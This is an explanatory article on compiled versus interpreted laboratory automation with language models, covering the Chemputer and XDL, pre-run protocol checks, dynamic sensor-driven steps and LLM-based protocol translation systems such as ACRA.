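# Compiled and interpreted laboratory automation with language models

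## The two approaches and where the distinction comes from

Laboratory automation uses machines and software to carry out experiments that people would otherwise do by hand, with tasks such as dispensing liquids, heating, stirring and taking readings. Pipetting robots and programmable pumps have been on the market for years, but instructing them is harder. A scientist writes a protocol (the instructions for an experiment) for another scientist, who can fill in missing details, while a pump needs a volume, a rate and a port number.

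Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, offer two ways to close that gap. In compiled automation, a person or a model rewrites the whole protocol as a program with fixed syntax and meaning before the experiment starts. Ordinary software checks this formal protocol and translates it into commands, which the instruments carry out without a language model. In interpreted automation, a language model chooses each step during the experiment, after receiving the result of the previous one. Hybrid automation mixes the two.

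The terms "compiled" and "interpreted" come from computing. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues applied them to laboratories in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, a long review of what language models can do for chemists, posted as a preprint in September 2025. They published a revised version, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, in *Chemical Reviews* in February 2026. Some of the differences between the two versions affect how far the comparison with computing holds.

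### From a protocol to instrument commands

A chemist can follow the instruction "add 100 µL of blue dye reagent to every occupied well" as written, but a robot must be told which wells (small cups in a plastic plate) are occupied, where the dye is and which pipette to use. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written protocols into work for machines and people, and uses this instruction as an example. The software first records it as a single operation with 17 target wells, then expands that into 17 separate liquid transfers. An adapter written for the particular robot converts each transfer into that robot's own commands. Researchers usually do this translation themselves, deciding the unstated details as they go, so two people may carry out the same protocol differently.

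The controller is the software that takes the translated protocol, sends commands to the instruments and schedules them. It can be simple. Li, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *High-throughput robotic colourimetric titrations using computer vision*, describe one at the University of Liverpool, built around a webcam and the OT-2, a commercial pipetting robot. A script on an ordinary PC writes the positions of the labware and the list of liquid transfers into configuration files and stores them on a shared server. A small computer inside the robot reads the files and moves the pipette. When a photograph is due, that computer moves the camera over the plate and leaves a short file on the server containing the word "run" or "done", and the PC triggers the webcam. The chain from scientist to protocol to controller to device works without a language model, provided somebody has written the scripts.

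### Language models, agents and tool calls

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce more text in reply to its input. It cannot open a valve by itself. An agent is a language model coupled to tools, which are ordinary software functions that search a database, run a calculation or operate an instrument. As Alampara and colleagues describe it, the model writes text containing a tool's name and its inputs, the framework around the model recognises that text and runs the tool, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

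The structured request is a tool call, and the surrounding framework is the harness. In a laboratory, the model might make a tool call to transfer 0.5 mL from the titrant bottle to the flask, and the reply might be a confirmation, a sensor reading or an error message. The model never drives the pump directly. People write the harness and can put limits in it, such as a rule that rejects any single addition above 2 mL.

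Many agents repeat a cycle of reasoning about the goal, making a tool call and reading the result. This cycle is called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". It suits interpreted automation well, but an agent can also use it to write and test a program that later runs without the agent.

### Compilers and interpreters

Programmers write source code, which people can read, but a processor executes binary machine code. A compiler translates an entire program into machine code before the program runs, while an interpreter translates and executes it one instruction at a time. C++ and Fortran are the usual examples of compiled languages, and Python and JavaScript of interpreted ones. Compiled programs run faster, and the compiler catches many mistakes before the program runs. Interpreted programs are easier to change and try out, but a mistake on line 900 may stay hidden until that line runs.

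The line between compiled and interpreted languages is less sharp than textbooks suggest. Batchelder, in *Is Python interpreted or compiled*, points out that Python also compiles source code into an intermediate form called bytecode, which a virtual machine (a program that imitates a processor) then executes. Java does the same, but people tend to call it compiled because the programmer has to run its compiler as a separate step, whereas Python compiles automatically. It is therefore more useful to ask when translation happens in a given set-up, and this question applies to laboratories better than the labels do.

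### The transfer to laboratories

Alampara and colleagues start from the observation that computer simulations and bench experiments both move from a plan to instructions, then to execution and analysis. In both cases, something has to turn the plan into instructions, either all at once or step by step.

By their definition, compiled automation begins with a protocol in a formal language, either a general one such as Python or a domain-specific one such as XDL, which has commands like Add, Stir and Filter. A "chemical compiler" converts the protocol into low-level code for the specific hardware, and the controller sends that code to the instruments. The language model, if one is used, translates the protocol from English into the formal language. In interpreted automation, the model breaks the protocol into steps and sends them one by one to be executed. After each step it receives a signal,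 perhaps data or an error, which can change what it does next. Their leading example is Coscientist, a system built on GPT-4 that wrote and ran robot code as it went.

Python is the standard example of an interpreted programming language, but the review also calls it the *de facto* language of compiled automation. In the laboratory sense, a protocol is compiled if all of it exists in checkable form before the first command runs. A Python script that a chemist finishes on Monday, simulates on Tuesday and runs unchanged on Wednesday is therefore compiled.

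### One titration, written both ways

The review uses the instruction "titrate the solution until it turns purple" as its example. A titration measures how much of a substance a sample contains. The chemist adds a solution of known strength, the titrant, a little at a time until the mixture changes colour. The volume of titrant needed to reach this endpoint gives the amount of the substance.

Alampara and colleagues describe the interpreted version in words only. The pseudocode below spells out both versions, with illustrative numbers. Here is the compiled one:

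```
before the run:
    purple  = hue between 270 and 310 degrees,
              saturation above 20 percent
    portion = 0.10 mL
    limit   = 200 additions

during the run:
    repeat up to limit:
        dispense portion into flask
        stir for 10 seconds
        colour = read colour sensor
        if colour is purple:
            report total volume and stop
    report "no endpoint found" and stop
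```

The interpreted version looks like this:

```
before the run:
    goal    = "titrate the solution until it turns purple"
    tools   = dispense(volume), stir(seconds),
              read_colour(), finish(report)
    history = empty

during the run:
    repeat:
        request = model's next tool call,
                  given goal, tools and history
        if request is finish: stop
        result = harness checks request and carries it out
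        add request and result to history
```

The second listing doesn't specify a portion size or define purple. The model might start by adding 1 mL at a time and reading the sensor after each addition. When a violet tint appears and then fades on stirring, it might drop to 0.05 mL, then finish once the colour has lasted half a minute. A practised chemist works in much the same way. But the model might also stop at a pink that a chemist would not accept, or add 5 mL too early and overshoot, which can't be undone because the titrant can't be removed from the flask.

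Both programs contain a loop and respond to the sensor, but they differ in who sets the stopping condition and when. In the compiled version, someone defined purple in numbers before the run, and the software only compares each reading with those numbers. In the interpreted version, the model decides at each reading what counts as purple. This makes the compiled version much easier to check. Anyone can work out from the first listing that at most 20 mL will enter the flask, and can confirm that the flask holds that much. The second listing gives no maximum volume unless the harness imposes one.

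A compiled protocol can include branches, as the compiled listing does. Alampara and colleagues therefore go too far in the published review when they write that deciding in real time allows branching and conditional logic "impossible in precompiled protocols". In the preprint, they wrote more carefully that the author of a compiled protocol must write any decision logic into it in advance or hand that logic to a separate layer of control. The compiled program cannot deal with something nobody thought of, such as a bubble on the colour sensor.

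Real titrations by fixed program can be even simpler. The Liverpool robot of Li and colleagues, which measures hydrogen peroxide with purple potassium permanganate, has no stopping condition. It makes 12 additions of 5 µL to each of four wells per sample and photographs the plate after every addition. The PC then calculates the endpoint by fitting a curve to the colour readings. Overshooting does no harm, because the curve shows where the change occurred. The program's one branch comes before the titration, when the robot tries four strengths of permanganate in spare wells and selects one using a fixed colour rule. Over more than 200 samples, the results agreed with a standard manual method to within about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

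Fixed rules can also outperform human visual judgement. *A low-cost automated titration system for colorimetric endpoint detection* (2023) pairs a spectral sensor with a small hobbyist computer to measure water hardness. The system did better than manual dosing and visual judgement, regardless of the analyst's experience. There is little reason to have a language model judge every reading when chemists already understand the colour change well, but there is more reason when nobody can write the rule in advance.

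### The preprint's comparison table

Alampara and colleagues ended the preprint's discussion with a table of ratings:

| Approach | Flexibility | Adaptivity | Reproducibility | Safety | Effort to set up | Readiness for industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | Low | None | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Interpreted | High | During the run | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Hybrid | Medium | From one run to the next | High | Medium | High | Low |

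The preprint's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the surrounding text explains them. It rates compiled automation high on safety because software can simulate or check the protocol before it reaches the hardware. It rates interpreted automation low on safety because a model that controls instruments may come up with actions nobody anticipated. Interpreted automation rates only medium on reproducibility, since a small change in the prompt can change the output and companies can alter closed models over time. The low ratings for industrial readiness reflect expensive robots, proprietary interfaces and the record-keeping that clinical and industrial users require. The rating of "None" for compiled automation's adaptivity is hard to reconcile with the preprint's remark that a protocol can contain decision logic, and "None beyond what the protocol's author foresaw" would be more accurate.

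The ratings in the table date from September 2025. They reflect what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had shown by then, because the laboratory systems that the review discusses at greatest length ran on those models.

The published version's section on running experiments does not include the table, but it covers much of the same content in prose, and Alampara and colleagues write there that current systems "remain prototypes". The two versions differ on setup effort. The table lists the overhead as medium for compiled automation and high for interpreted. In the published text, Alampara and colleagues instead single out the compiled approach, writing that the work of putting protocols into a formal language often outweighs the benefit for typical laboratory workflows.

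Both statements could be true if they count different kinds of work. Compiled automation requires every new protocol to be formalised. Interpreted automation needs a large effort once, on tools, harness and limits, and perhaps little for each experiment after that. The authors do not say this, so it is only one possible reading. If it is right, the verdict on compiled automation depends on how much work formalisation takes, and language models are reducing that work. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) reports on an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that produced a complete colour-mixing protocol in about three minutes. The agent got the protocol right at the first attempt in 33 of 35 trials, and in 97 per cent of 65 trials across four different prompts. The laboratory was virtual and the task simple, so it is unclear how much of this work would be saved on a crowded physical bench.

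### Where the analogy strains

In computing, a compiler and an interpreter process a program at different times, but, bugs aside, the program means the same thing with either one. A language model used as an interpreter also has to fill in what the instructions leave out. "Until it turns purple" does not specify a portion size, a stirring time or a shade, so the model has to choose them, and in doing so it designs part of the experiment. In compiled automation, the model writes the source code and conventional software compiles it. The same model can therefore be a translator in compiled automation and a decision-maker in interpreted automation, a difference that is easy to miss because the two names are a matching pair.

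A late error can also be harder to recover from in a laboratory than in software. A programmer can usually fix a script that crashes halfway and run it again, but an experiment that fails halfway may have used up the only sample.

The word "agent" also doesn't settle which approach a system takes. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* makes tool calls throughout, but it uses them to load the laboratory's description, register a finished protocol and submit a campaign of 30 experiments. The steps are written before the first experiment begins.

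Most systems fall somewhere between compiled and interpreted, depending on how much their builders decide in advance. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an agent near the interpreted end that must work out the composition of unknown mixtures. It designs its own dilutions and reference samples, runs them, and makes adjustments during the run, without being told the correct compositions.

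*AgentChemist* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) settles more of the procedure beforehand. Its robot titrates by squeezing a rubber-bulb pipette drop by drop. Before the run, a language model writes out the stages of the experiment and the permitted moves between them. During the run, a second model monitors the cameras and the pH meter and signals when a stage is over. A fixed control loop dispenses the drops by closing the gripper at a steady rate, pausing whenever the pH shifts until it settles. In one titration of maleic acid, the robot worked for nearly eight hours. Three parallel experiments gave the acid's two pKa values (its dissociation constants on a logarithmic scale) to within 2.6 and 1.6 per cent of the literature values. The model signals the endpoint when the pH has stayed within 0.05 of 12.5 for more than five seconds. A single line of ordinary code could apply that test, so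 even a system that runs models throughout may leave them little to judge at the endpoint.

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), the model only chooses the next dye mixture after each measurement, and a conventional program does the dispensing and measuring. The model matched the target colours in fewer rounds than Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing the next experiment from the results so far. Having the model also compose the physical steps is future work.

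LabCompiler takes the compiled approach, but it does not automate every step. Li and colleagues give the system a list of 45 devices and what each can do. It groups related actions, assigns each group to a device that can perform it, and leaves the rest as instructions for a person. A compiled protocol can therefore be complete and checkable on paper even when a person still has to do some of the steps, such as carrying a plate across the room.

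## What a compiled protocol contains and how it reaches the instruments

The best-documented system for compiled automation is the Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot that Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow introduced in 2019. It makes compounds in batches, as a chemist does at the bench, using pumps and valves to move liquids between reagent bottles, a reactor, a filter and an evaporator. At first, users had to translate every synthesis into low-level hardware commands. Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020), in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature*, called this laborious and error-prone, and presented XDL, the Chemical Description Language, to replace it.

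### Reagents, vessels and steps

An XDL file names the vessels and the reagents, then lists the steps of the procedure. One of Mehr and colleagues' examples is a written instruction to add 125 mL of acetic acid with stirring and heat the mixture at 87 °C for 15 hours. In slightly simplified XDL, it looks like this:

```
<Component id="reactor" type="reactor"/>
<Reagent name="acetic acid"/>
<Add vessel="reactor" reagent="acetic acid" volume="125 mL" stir="true"/>
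<HeatChill vessel="reactor" temp="87 °C" time="15 h" stir="true"/>
```

The compiled protocol is written in XML, a general text format for structured data that marks elements with angle brackets. JSON, another common format, is used only for the hardware graph, which is stored in a separate file.

Each step has a name and a set of properties, and none of the four lines mentions a pump, a valve or a port. The word "reactor" doesn't refer to a particular piece of glassware either. When Mehr and colleagues synthesised the anaesthetic lidocaine, the software picked a jacketed filter as the reactor because it could both heat the mixture and filter the product.

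By 2020 the language had 44 top-level steps, including Add, Separate and Evaporate. Some stand for several operations, such as Recrystallize, which breaks down into heating, stirring and cooling. The software has to assign each property of the step to the right operation. The time a chemist gives for a recrystallisation, for example, applies to the cooling, after the solid has dissolved.

The software also tracks which chemicals are in each vessel throughout the procedure. It can use this record to fill in details that the written protocol leaves out, such as the temperature at which a given solvent boils under reflux. But the record is based on the commands, so if a pump delivers 90 mL instead of 125 mL and no sensor detects the error, the record is wrong from then on.

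### The hardware graph

The hardware graph lists the flasks, valves, pumps and other devices on a platform, and the tubes that join them. *A programmable modular robot for the synthesis of molecular machines* (Rauschen, Ayme and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard Chemputer, in which six pumps and six valves form a chain called the backbone. Each valve has one port for its pump and six others. Waste lines and links between neighbouring valves occupy some of these, leaving 20 ports across the backbone for reagents and equipment. The graph records what is connected to each of these 20 ports.

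The software needs both the procedure and the graph to compile. In the Cronin Group's published example, one line of Python loads `procedure.xdl` and a second prepares it for execution with `procedure_graph.json`. The software checks the graph for everything the procedure requires. For the acetic acid example, it needs a path from the acid bottle to the reactor, a stirrer, and a heater whose range includes 87 °C. If a module is missing or doesn't meet the requirements, the software reports it, and the chemist can change either the equipment or the procedure.

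This check only compares two files. Mehr and colleagues leave it to the chemist to make sure that the real bottles and tubes match the graph. If somebody connects toluene to the port that the graph lists as acetic acid, the procedure compiles without an error and the robot adds toluene.

### From steps to pump strokes

Next, the software expands each XDL step into smaller steps, and expands those again, until only operations remain that the hardware can perform directly. Mehr and colleagues call the program that does this a chemical virtual machine, while Alampara and colleagues use the name Chempiler for the software that turns XDL into instructions for a particular platform. For the Add step above, on a platform with 25 mL syringes, the result might look roughly like this (the numbers and command names are illustrative):

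```
start stirrer on reactor
draw 2 mL from acetic acid flask into pump 1
push 2 mL from pump 1 to waste
repeat 5 times:
    draw 25 mL from acetic acid flask into pump 1
    push 25 mL from pump 1 to reactor
rinse pump 1 and the shared tubing with solvent
```

The software, not the chemist, added the lines about waste and rinsing. The first small draw primes the tube, because air in the tube would make the first portion too small. The rinse stops acetic acid from contaminating the next liquid to pass along the backbone. The software places the cleaning steps and selects the solvent based on the order of operations and a set of chemical compatibility rules. A chemist can therefore write the procedure as they would for the bench, without accounting for the tubing.

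Rauschen and colleagues used the Chemputer to make four rotaxanes, molecules in which a ring is trapped on an axle and can slide along it. The route's four chemical steps expanded into about 800 basic operations over 60 hours.

Rauschen and colleagues also found that the compiler relies on assumptions about the plumbing. To save space, they attached extra valves to the backbone valves, so that the platform needed four pumps and ten valves instead of twelve of each. The existing software could not handle this branched layout, so they rewrote the path-finding code to flush the waste outlet at the end of each branch and to send the excess from priming along a different tube. Emptying the excess through the tube that had just been primed would have undone the priming.

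Mehr and colleagues ran 12 syntheses from the literature on the Chemputer without extra programming or changes to the hardware. The yield of lidocaine was 53 per cent. A five-step synthesis of AlkylFluor, a reagent for adding fluorine to molecules, had an overall yield of 23 per cent, an average of about 75 per cent per step.

### Other protocol languages

Biologists had a similar language ten years before XDL. Ananthanarayanan and Thies (2010), in *Biocoder*, set out to replace written methods, which were often vague or incomplete. One paper they cite described its method "as described previously", and a reader had to follow four references back through almost 15 years to find the protocol. BioCoder is a C++ library that requires biologists to specify details that prose leaves open. For instance, it replaces the many English words for mixing with a scale from 1 (tap) to 4 (vortex). Volumes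 can stay as symbols, so that the same protocol could suit a test tube or a microfluidic chip. Ananthanarayanan and Thies wrote 66 protocols this way but did not run any of them on a robot. Instead, BioCoder turned the code back into readable English, and a biologist carried out the most complex protocol, on plant DNA, with that text as her only guide.

Other languages make different things explicit. Autoprotocol, which came from the cloud-laboratory company Transcriptic, lists containers and the instructions to apply to them, in JSON. LabOP, the Laboratory Open Protocol language, also records how samples and data pass from one step to the next, so that software can export the same protocol for people or for robots. A Python script for an Opentrons pipetting robot specifies the deck slot of every plate and the pipette to use, which makes it precise but ties it to that type of robot. In Roboliq,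 another pipetting language, a protocol declares plates and liquids, while most types of equipment appear only in the robot's configuration, according to the *Simple Protocols* chapter of its manual.

Laboratories also combine these languages, with one calling another. The documentation of *rpl workcell*, software for a laboratory with 12 modules, describes a four-step workflow: move a plate to an Opentrons robot, run a protocol file there, move the plate to a camera, and take a picture. The workflow notation doesn't depend on the hardware, but the protocol file lists actions for that one robot. Moving the workflow to a laboratory with another brand of pipetting robot therefore means rewriting the liquid-handling part.

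### Running one protocol on two platforms

An XDL file can run on a second platform if the new machine can perform every basic operation that the procedure expands into. The machine also needs suitable volume and temperature ranges, and tubing or an arm to move material from each vessel to the next. Software can check all of this against a hardware graph. Checking whether the same step has the same chemical effect on both machines is much harder.

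Canty and Abolhasani (2024), in *Reproducibility in automated chemistry laboratories using computer science abstractions*, explain the difficulty using contracts, a software engineering term for what one piece of code guarantees to another. A contract for transferring material might require a source, a destination and an amount, and guarantee that either the amount arrives or an error comes back. A pipette, a pump and a powder hopper can all meet this contract. But it leaves out that the pipette tip is now dirty and the source bottle is emptier, which sometimes matters. Writing every such detail into the contract makes the protocol depend on equipment that another laboratory may not have. In flow chemistry, for example, reagents react as they move through a tube, so a chemist who wants to repeat the reaction in a flask needs both the flow rate and the tube's volume to work out the reaction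 time.

The evidence for portability is limited. Mehr and colleagues compiled the synthesis of a large metal-oxide cluster for a second robot in their group, which used a different set of commands, and the robot made the compound. That robot could neither heat nor filter, so it could run only some of the Chemputer's procedures, and the software flagged the steps it could not do. The experiment shows that the translation works for a second set of commands, but it is much weaker evidence that a different laboratory, with different glassware and different people setting it up, would get the same yield. In *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2026), Gahler, Thomas and colleagues list four kinds of platform that ran XDL by January 2026: the Chemputer, Opentrons robots and two systems called RoboticArmXDL and Baristabot.

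Mehr and colleagues also estimated how much the hardware limits which procedures can be run. They used software to list the equipment needed for each of 523 published procedures, based on the text. They estimated that a platform with the six most basic modules could run about 60 per cent of them, but nobody ran the procedures to check.

Portability is also harder because companies and research groups each give their machines their own commands. Mehr and colleagues require a platform to have an open programming interface before it can be added to their system. If the manufacturer doesn't provide one, the compiler has nothing to translate into. Even with access, somebody has to write a driver for each instrument. For *An integrated self-optimizing programmable chemical synthesis and reaction engine* (2024), Leonov, Hammer and colleagues wrote a separate Python package to give spectrometers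 and a liquid chromatograph from several manufacturers a common set of commands, but still needed macros to fully control the chromatograph. Alampara and colleagues conclude that no standard for formal protocols has been widely adopted, and that one would require agreement on device interfaces as well as on the language.

### Conditions and loops written in advance

Whether a compiled protocol can respond to events depends on whether its loops and conditionals remain after compilation. BioCoder resolves any loop or "if" in the biologist's C++ code during compilation and produces a plain list of steps. For a language like that, Alampara and colleagues are right that a precompiled protocol cannot branch.

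XDL, by contrast, gained steps that depend on live measurements, such as adding a reagent until the colour changes. Mehr and colleagues had planned for such steps, and Leonov and colleagues built them. They fitted the Chemputer with cheap sensors for temperature, colour, acidity, conductivity, room conditions and the presence of liquid in a tube, and added what they call dynamic steps to the language. Whereas an ordinary step always expands into the same operations, a dynamic step contains fixed rules that determine the next operations from the current state, so the operations can differ from run to run.

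The clearest example is the oxidation of a thioether with hydrogen peroxide, which releases so much heat that the reaction can run away. The published procedure requires the mixture to stay below 75 °C. A chemist would watch the thermometer and stop adding peroxide when the temperature climbs too fast. The dynamic step does the same by inserting a wait whenever the temperature passes a threshold. With it, the Chemputer ran the reaction on a 25-gram scale, ten times larger than before, and kept the mixture below the limit throughout the addition.

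A fuller version of such a step might look like this. The pause follows Leonov and colleagues' design, while the numbers and the other safeguards are illustrative:

```
repeat until 50 mL of peroxide is in the reactor:
    add 1 mL
    if temperature is above 65 °C:
        wait until it is below 55 °C
        if the wait exceeds 30 minutes:
            stop and alert the operator

at any time, if temperature is above 75 °C:
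    stop the addition and cool at full power

if the pump reports an error:
    close the valve, keep cooling, alert the operator
```

The loop at the top repeats an action until a condition holds. The 30-minute rule is a time limit, without which a broken cooler could leave the robot waiting forever. The 75 °C rule is a monitor that runs alongside the main steps, because the temperature can jump between two additions. The last rule is an exception handler, which specifies what the controller does when a command fails. Without a handler, many programs halt, and halting with the cooling off could be the most dangerous option here.

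Leonov and colleagues also used a colour sensor to decide when to end a reaction. They made nitriles from aldehydes with ammonia and iodine. The iodine's colour fades as the reaction uses it up, but how long this takes depends on the aldehyde, so a fixed time would need a supervised trial for each one. Their first rule, to stop at a certain colour reading, was unreliable because the light in the room changed. A rule based on how fast the colour was changing worked better. The purple threshold in the titration example would be unreliable for the same reason on a bench near a window.

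XDL gained more general conditions only recently. Gahler and colleagues added a Measure step, which compares a sensor reading with a value and stores "true" or "false" under a label. Any later step can depend on that result. For instance, a protocol can measure whether a mixture is red, then quench the reaction (stop it with another chemical) if it is, or transfer the mixture elsewhere if it isn't. A step can also depend on several conditions, such as the mixture being red, below 50 °C and within a certain pH range. Their paper appeared in January 2026, a few weeks before the published version of Alampara and colleagues' review, so the review's claim was closer to the truth for XDL than for Python, which has always had conditions. But the claim wasn't fully true even for XDL, because Leonov and colleagues had published their dynamic steps two years earlier.

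Gahler and colleagues showed that XDL can express any procedure that an ordinary programming language can, within the limits of the equipment. They had a Chemputer imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that can carry out any algorithm. Vials of coloured liquid served as the machine's memory, and a camera read them. Following the machine's rules, the robot added 5 and 3 by filling and emptying vials.

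Because of this freedom, no program can determine, for every possible protocol in such a language, whether it will ever finish or, for example, how much acid it will add. Gahler and colleagues mention this only in passing. A limit on each loop, like the 200 additions in the titration example, lets a pre-run check give a firm answer, so it is worth having even when the protocol's author is sure that the loop will end.

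### Procedures as reusable functions

Programmers reuse code by putting it in a function, which they can call with different inputs. *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* (Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea to XDL as blueprints. A blueprint contains a general procedure, with amounts given in proportion to one another instead of in grams and millilitres. The chemist supplies the reagents and the scale, and the software calculates the quantities from the reagents' densities and molecular weights.

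The researchers tested blueprints on three related catalysts, each made in three chemical steps. The robot ran without interruption for 34 to 38 hours per catalyst and produced between 2.1 and 3.5 grams of each, in yields of 58, 77 and 46 per cent. A chemist who made a version of the second catalyst by hand got 83 per cent, compared with the robot's 77. Between syntheses, the researchers changed little except the starting material and one acid. They had to change the acid because the one used for the first catalyst gave by-products or destroyed the intermediate in the other two. Changing the acid in XDL meant replacing a single input, although they later gave the second acid its own blueprint with a better clean-up procedure. The study took 13 automated runs and gave 12 products besides the catalysts, in yields of 42 to 97 per cent.

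The study also shows that scheduling can slow the breakdown of a catalyst. The third catalyst dissolves in water, so a chemist can recover and reuse it, but it slowly breaks down while it sits in the acidic solution. Šiaučiulis and colleagues put the recovery of the catalyst in a main queue and set up side queues so that the robot could purify one batch while the next was reacting. When they ran the same operations one after another, the catalyst broke down faster and later batches turned out worse. With the queues, one dose of catalyst was used in four reactions over nearly 28 hours. A single nested loop was enough to make four different products from two aldehydes and two nitrostyrenes. That program took almost exactly as long as one that made four batches of the same product.

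Measurements can also set quantities used later in a synthesis. The last step of Rauschen and colleagues' rotaxane route needs a precise amount of acid, because too little leaves the ring off the axle and too much blocks the reaction that caps the axle's end. The right amount depends on how much material the earlier steps produced, which nobody knows in advance. The robot therefore adds a known quantity of a reference compound and takes an NMR spectrum (a measurement that shows how much of each compound is present). It then calculates the yield and scales the acid to match, using a formula written before the run. Rauschen and colleagues believed theirs was the first automated multistep synthesis to make such an adjustment.

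### Changing the numbers between runs

The dynamic steps also let the Chemputer improve a procedure over repeated runs. Leonov and colleagues' software, which uses no language model, runs an XDL procedure, measures the product and passes the result to an optimisation algorithm. The algorithm proposes new values for quantities such as temperature, time and amounts, which the software uses in the next run.

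In one test, the system raised the yield of a four-component reaction by 38 per cent relative to the published conditions in 30 experiments. In another, it took 40 experiments to find conditions that used up all the starting material. In a third, a score combining yield and purity improved by only 10 per cent over 26 experiments. Leonov and colleagues say that choosing conditions at random was a strong baseline, so the gains may owe more to the automation than to the algorithms.

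The most interesting result came from a reaction that the group had discovered earlier by automated search. Its yield started at 27 per cent and rose to 49 per cent after 37 experiments. The researchers then saw that several of the best results lay at the edge of the range they had allowed, at the lowest temperature and the highest concentration of one reagent. They widened the limits, and 13 more experiments raised the yield to 77 per cent. The wider limits let the algorithm choose temperatures at which the pure solvent would freeze, which few chemists would have tried.

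### What the author has to foresee

In real chemistry experiments, the Chemputer has run loops, branches, alarms and calculations based on fresh measurements, but, as with the titration program, the author has to foresee the event. In Leonov and colleagues' thioether oxidation, a rule kept the temperature under control while the peroxide went in. The published procedure then called for heating the mixture to 85 °C, and during that step the temperature rose out of control. The probe recorded the rise, but the protocol had no rule for that stage because nobody had expected trouble there. One more dynamic step would let the protocol respond to the rise.

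In other cases, the author knows what could go wrong but has no reliable way to measure it. Rauschen and colleagues wanted their robot to detect when a reaction had finished. Following particular peaks in the NMR spectrum requires knowing beforehand where they will be, which is a problem for new compounds. Software that finds the peaks itself can go wrong when signals shift or change shape during the reaction. The team instead compared each whole spectrum with the first and waited for the difference to level off, and they recommend combining this with chemical knowledge. When one aldehyde reacted far more slowly than the other, a person read the measurements and changed the reaction time in the XDL file.

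Šiaučiulis and colleagues had a similar problem with their recycled catalyst. It worked faster than expected in the first cycle, which spoiled the selectivity, and more slowly by the fourth, which left some starting material unreacted. The robot had no sensor for the catalyst's condition, so the researchers inferred the problem from the products, then shortened the first reaction and lengthened the last.

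Some hardware failures can be foreseen. The most common serious fault on the Chemputer is a broken syringe, so Leonov and colleagues pointed a camera at the pumps and had software check the images for differences from a working syringe. When the software finds one, it alerts the operator, who decides what to do about the half-finished reaction.

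## How a model writes a formal protocol and what is caught before the run

Before a Chemputer can repeat a published synthesis, somebody has to turn the paper's prose into a formal protocol written in XDL. A language model can do this, but its first draft often contains mistakes, and a robot will carry out a wrong step as written. Most systems therefore put the draft through pre-run checks and have the model correct any errors found.

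### Draft, check, revise

The model writes a draft from the written protocol, a description of the formal language and usually a list of the available equipment. A checker, which may be ordinary software, a simulator or a second language model, returns a list of errors in the draft. The harness adds this list to the model's input, and the model writes a new draft. The loop stops when the checker finds no errors or the model has used up its attempts.

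Suppose a written protocol reads: "Add methanol (50 mL) to the acid in the reactor. Stir vigorously under reflux for 2 h, cool to room temperature and filter." A first draft in simplified XDL might be:

```
1  Add        reactor   methanol   50 mL
2  HeatChill  reactor   65 deg     2 h     stir at 2000 rpm
3  Filter     reactor
```

Three checks could then correct it in turn:

| Check | Error returned | Revision |
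|---|---|---|
| Parser, which reads the file by the grammar of the language | Line 2 has an unknown unit, "deg" | "65 deg" becomes "65 °C" |
| Critic, a second model that compares the draft with the written protocol | The written protocol cools the mixture before filtering | A new line cools the reactor to 25 °C |
| Simulation of the steps on a particular robot | 2,000 rpm is above the stirrer's limit | The speed becomes 600 rpm |

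The word "vigorously" doesn't specify a number, so the model picked both speeds. The simulation can show that 2,000 rpm is too fast for the stirrer, but not whether 600 rpm is fast enough for the reaction.

The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* uses a loop of this kind, and its software also draws the protocol as a diagram that a scientist can edit by hand. Designers limit the number of attempts, to between three and twelve in the systems below, partly because revision does not always help. In *PRISM*, Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that some models' later drafts were worse than their earlier ones because the models added redundant steps, raised volumes to impractical levels or changed correct steps.

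### How the checks developed

In 2020, Vaucher and colleagues trained a neural network to turn the sentences of chemical procedures into lists of actions such as adding, stirring and filtering. Their system had no checker to send errors back to the network. CLAIRify, a system from 2023, added one. A general-purpose language model wrote a protocol in XDL, the checker tested it against the syntax and some hand-written rules, and the model revised its draft until it passed. Hsu and colleagues point out that these rules could not establish whether the equipment could physically carry out the protocol.

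Shi, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, divided protocol translation into three levels. At the syntax level, software has to match every operation with its reagents and conditions, and make loops such as "repeat until the endpoint" explicit. At the semantics level, every setting needs a value. "Room temperature" has to become a number, and a centrifuge step needs a speed and a duration even if the text mentions neither. At the execution level, the software has to add up the effects of successive steps. If one step pours 35 mL of water into a flask and the next adds 25 mL, the flask must hold at least 60 mL, and checking each step separately would miss a flask that is too small for the total.

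To make such checks possible, Shi and colleagues' software follows each reagent from the step that produces it to the step that uses it up. If a reagent is left over at the end, the translation probably lacks a step. The method relies on the fact that in about nine out of ten cases in Vaucher and colleagues' data, an operation uses what the previous one produced.

The researchers tested the software on 75 experiments with 1,166 steps, mostly from biology, medicine and chemistry, and compared its output with translations by human experts. The average scores were above 85 per cent, but they measure how many words and phrases two texts share, so a translation with one badly wrong volume could still score well. The software also tended to rely on each sentence and its neighbours, while the experts considered the whole experiment.

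### ACRA: from a journal article to XDL

*Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes ACRA, a system that converts a chemistry paper into XDL for a particular robot. ACRA runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so its success rates reflect what models of that generation could do.

ACRA splits a paper and its supporting information into fragments, then collects the procedures, chemical names and measurements in one structured record. It extracted 717 procedures from ten papers and classed 427 as executable, 89 as general procedures for a family of compounds, and 201 as lacking necessary information. The researchers checked 39 procedures by hand and found that ACRA had classed only about two thirds of them correctly. Most of the mistakes involved chemicals or general instructions that the text referred to indirectly,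 for example by a number used elsewhere in the paper.

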